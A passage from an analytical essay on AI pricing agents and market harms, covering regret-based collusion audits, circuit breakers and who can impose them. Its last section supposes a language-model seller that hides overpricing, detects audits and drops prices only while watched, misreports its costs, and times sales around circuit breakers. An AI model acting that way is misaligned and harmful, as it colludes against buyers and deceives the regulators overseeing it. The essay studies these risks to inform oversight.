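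A seller can also pass by appearing to have higher costs. If a unit cost 1.21 instead of 1, 1.775 would be the best of the three prices against a rival charging the same. Hartline and colleagues let a seller pass if any plausible cost would explain its prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) tested this on Q-learning sellers that had settled on high prices. The audit caught them when the regulator had a precise estimate of their costs, but their estimated regret was low when the range of possible costs was much too wide. Regulators would therefore have to investigate costs as well as prices.

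The audit needs a lot of data showing what other prices would have earned. The 2024 version required sellers to try every price with some probability. The 2025 version drops this requirement but assumes the worst about prices a seller never tried. Claude sellers that settled on one price within 15 rounds would probably fail the audit, as would a perfectly competitive seller that never varied its price. This puts the burden of proof on the seller, which is a reasonable way to stop firms from benefiting from missing records.

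Regret is of little use for classifying crashes. A trader that sold just before prices collapsed may have no regret, because regret measures the trader's own lost profit, not harm to others. Calculating regret also holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, whereas a cascade happens because other traders react.

### Testing by remedy

DeepMind's scheme groups harms mainly by what would prevent them, so one could classify a collective harm by asking which remedies would work on it. The remedies for mistakes include making the system more capable, checking its actions before they take effect, and releasing it in stages. If these worked on a collective harm, there would be a practical reason to call it a mistake, whatever the agents knew.

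Greater capability could make price collusion less or more of a problem. Most of the Q-learning agents that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested could have earned more by exploiting their partners, so a better learner might well have ended the collusion. But the much more capable agents in Anthropic's game agreed on minimum prices, and different deep-learning methods have led to very different prices in the same market. In the 2010 crash, a better program would probably have helped, since the mutual fund had earlier made a sale more carefully, over hours instead of minutes.

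An action check works well against the runaway book price. A rule that no biology textbook, new or used, may cost more than $1,000 would have stopped both booksellers' programs, so the $23 million price counts as a mistake under this test, even though it took two sellers to produce it. The same rule would not flag a price of 1.775, or an order to sell 9 per cent of the last minute's volume. Identifying 1.775 as too high would require the competitive price, which can't be worked out without information about costs and demand.

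Releasing an agent in stages can be misleading. Margins at German petrol stations did not change significantly where only one station in the area used pricing software, so a trial at a single station might have found no problem. In Kohli's formula for market cascades, the loop gain grows in proportion to the share of the market that AI agents manage. With the invented figures used earlier, a 1 per cent fall in prices becomes 1.3 per cent when agents manage 5 per cent of the market, and 1.8 per cent when they manage 10 per cent. At 20 per cent, the formula gives a fall of 10 per cent, while a straight line through the first two results would give about 2.9 per cent.

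So the remedies for mistakes do not reliably prevent collusion or crashes. The alternatives act on the market as a whole.

### Circuit breakers and who can install them

A circuit breaker stops trading automatically when prices move too far too fast. During the pause, automated sellers cannot respond to each other's sales, and buyers have time to return. The circuit breaker works without anyone identifying which program was at fault or what information it had. The pause in Chicago in 2010 seems to have worked this way, but it applied to only one exchange.

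In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) raises, as a question for research, whether markets with AI agents need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", which would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank of England is working with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find which design features lead agents to herd. Breeden suggests this work could also explore whether agents' objectives might include public policy goals.

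The reference to faulty models may be too narrow. As far as anyone knows, most of the programs in the 2010 crash did what their owners had designed them to do. A switch triggered by evidence of a fault might never have stopped them, but one triggered by prices would have. Stopping every AI agent would also remove the ones that were buying. In Kohli's replay of the 2008 crash, agents bought before prices reached the bottom.

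A pause would not stop collusion, because trained pairs of sellers nearly always return to their high prices after a disturbance. The remedy has to permanently change how at least one seller behaves, for example by making it keep its regret low. Collusion and crashes therefore need different remedies, although the remedies for mistakes work badly on both.

They also differ in who can act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) sorts systems of language-model agents by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may have agreed to the same rules, or the agents may meet in an open environment with no central authority. On this view, an exchange can install a circuit breaker because its members have accepted its rules, and Amazon could cap prices in its own marketplace. Two rival shops with separate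 websites have no common operator, so only a competition authority or a new law could impose an audit on both.

Classifying harms by what prevents them is probably the most useful of the alternatives for regulators. But they can't classify a harm this way until they know what prevents it, and nobody knows that yet for new kinds of agents.

### An agent with something to hide

Suppose two sellers in separate markets each charge 1.775, as do their rivals. One seller is a Q-learning table, and the other is a language model that understands that buyers are paying too much and has decided not to mention it. Both harms arise in a market, and each seller has half the responsibility for the harm in its market and the same regret. Either seller would lower its price if its rival always charged the competitive price.

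The difference matters when someone audits the sellers. The Q-learning seller's only inputs are the last two prices, so it cannot detect an audit. The language model might find out about the audit and charge 1.473 until it ended. Hartline and colleagues give a similar reason for distrusting tests in simulated markets, citing the Volkswagen cars whose software reduced emissions during official tests. Their own audit is harder to cheat because it uses prices from real sales. A seller under constant audit would have to keep its regret low throughout, whatever its motives.

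But a seller that wants to deceive can look for what the audit does not cover. It could report a cost of 1.21 instead of 1, whereas a table cannot report anything, so its owner would have to lie. In a financial market, an agent that knew when a circuit breaker would stop trading could sell just before that point, which might trigger the pause sooner. Breeden also mentions evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use.

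The same good result is therefore weaker evidence about an agent that conceals things than about one with nothing to conceal. If a Q-learning seller now charges the competitive price, a regulator can be fairly confident that it will keep doing so as long as its Q-table and its rival stay the same. With the language model, the regulator would also want to know why the price came down, which none of the four tests covers.
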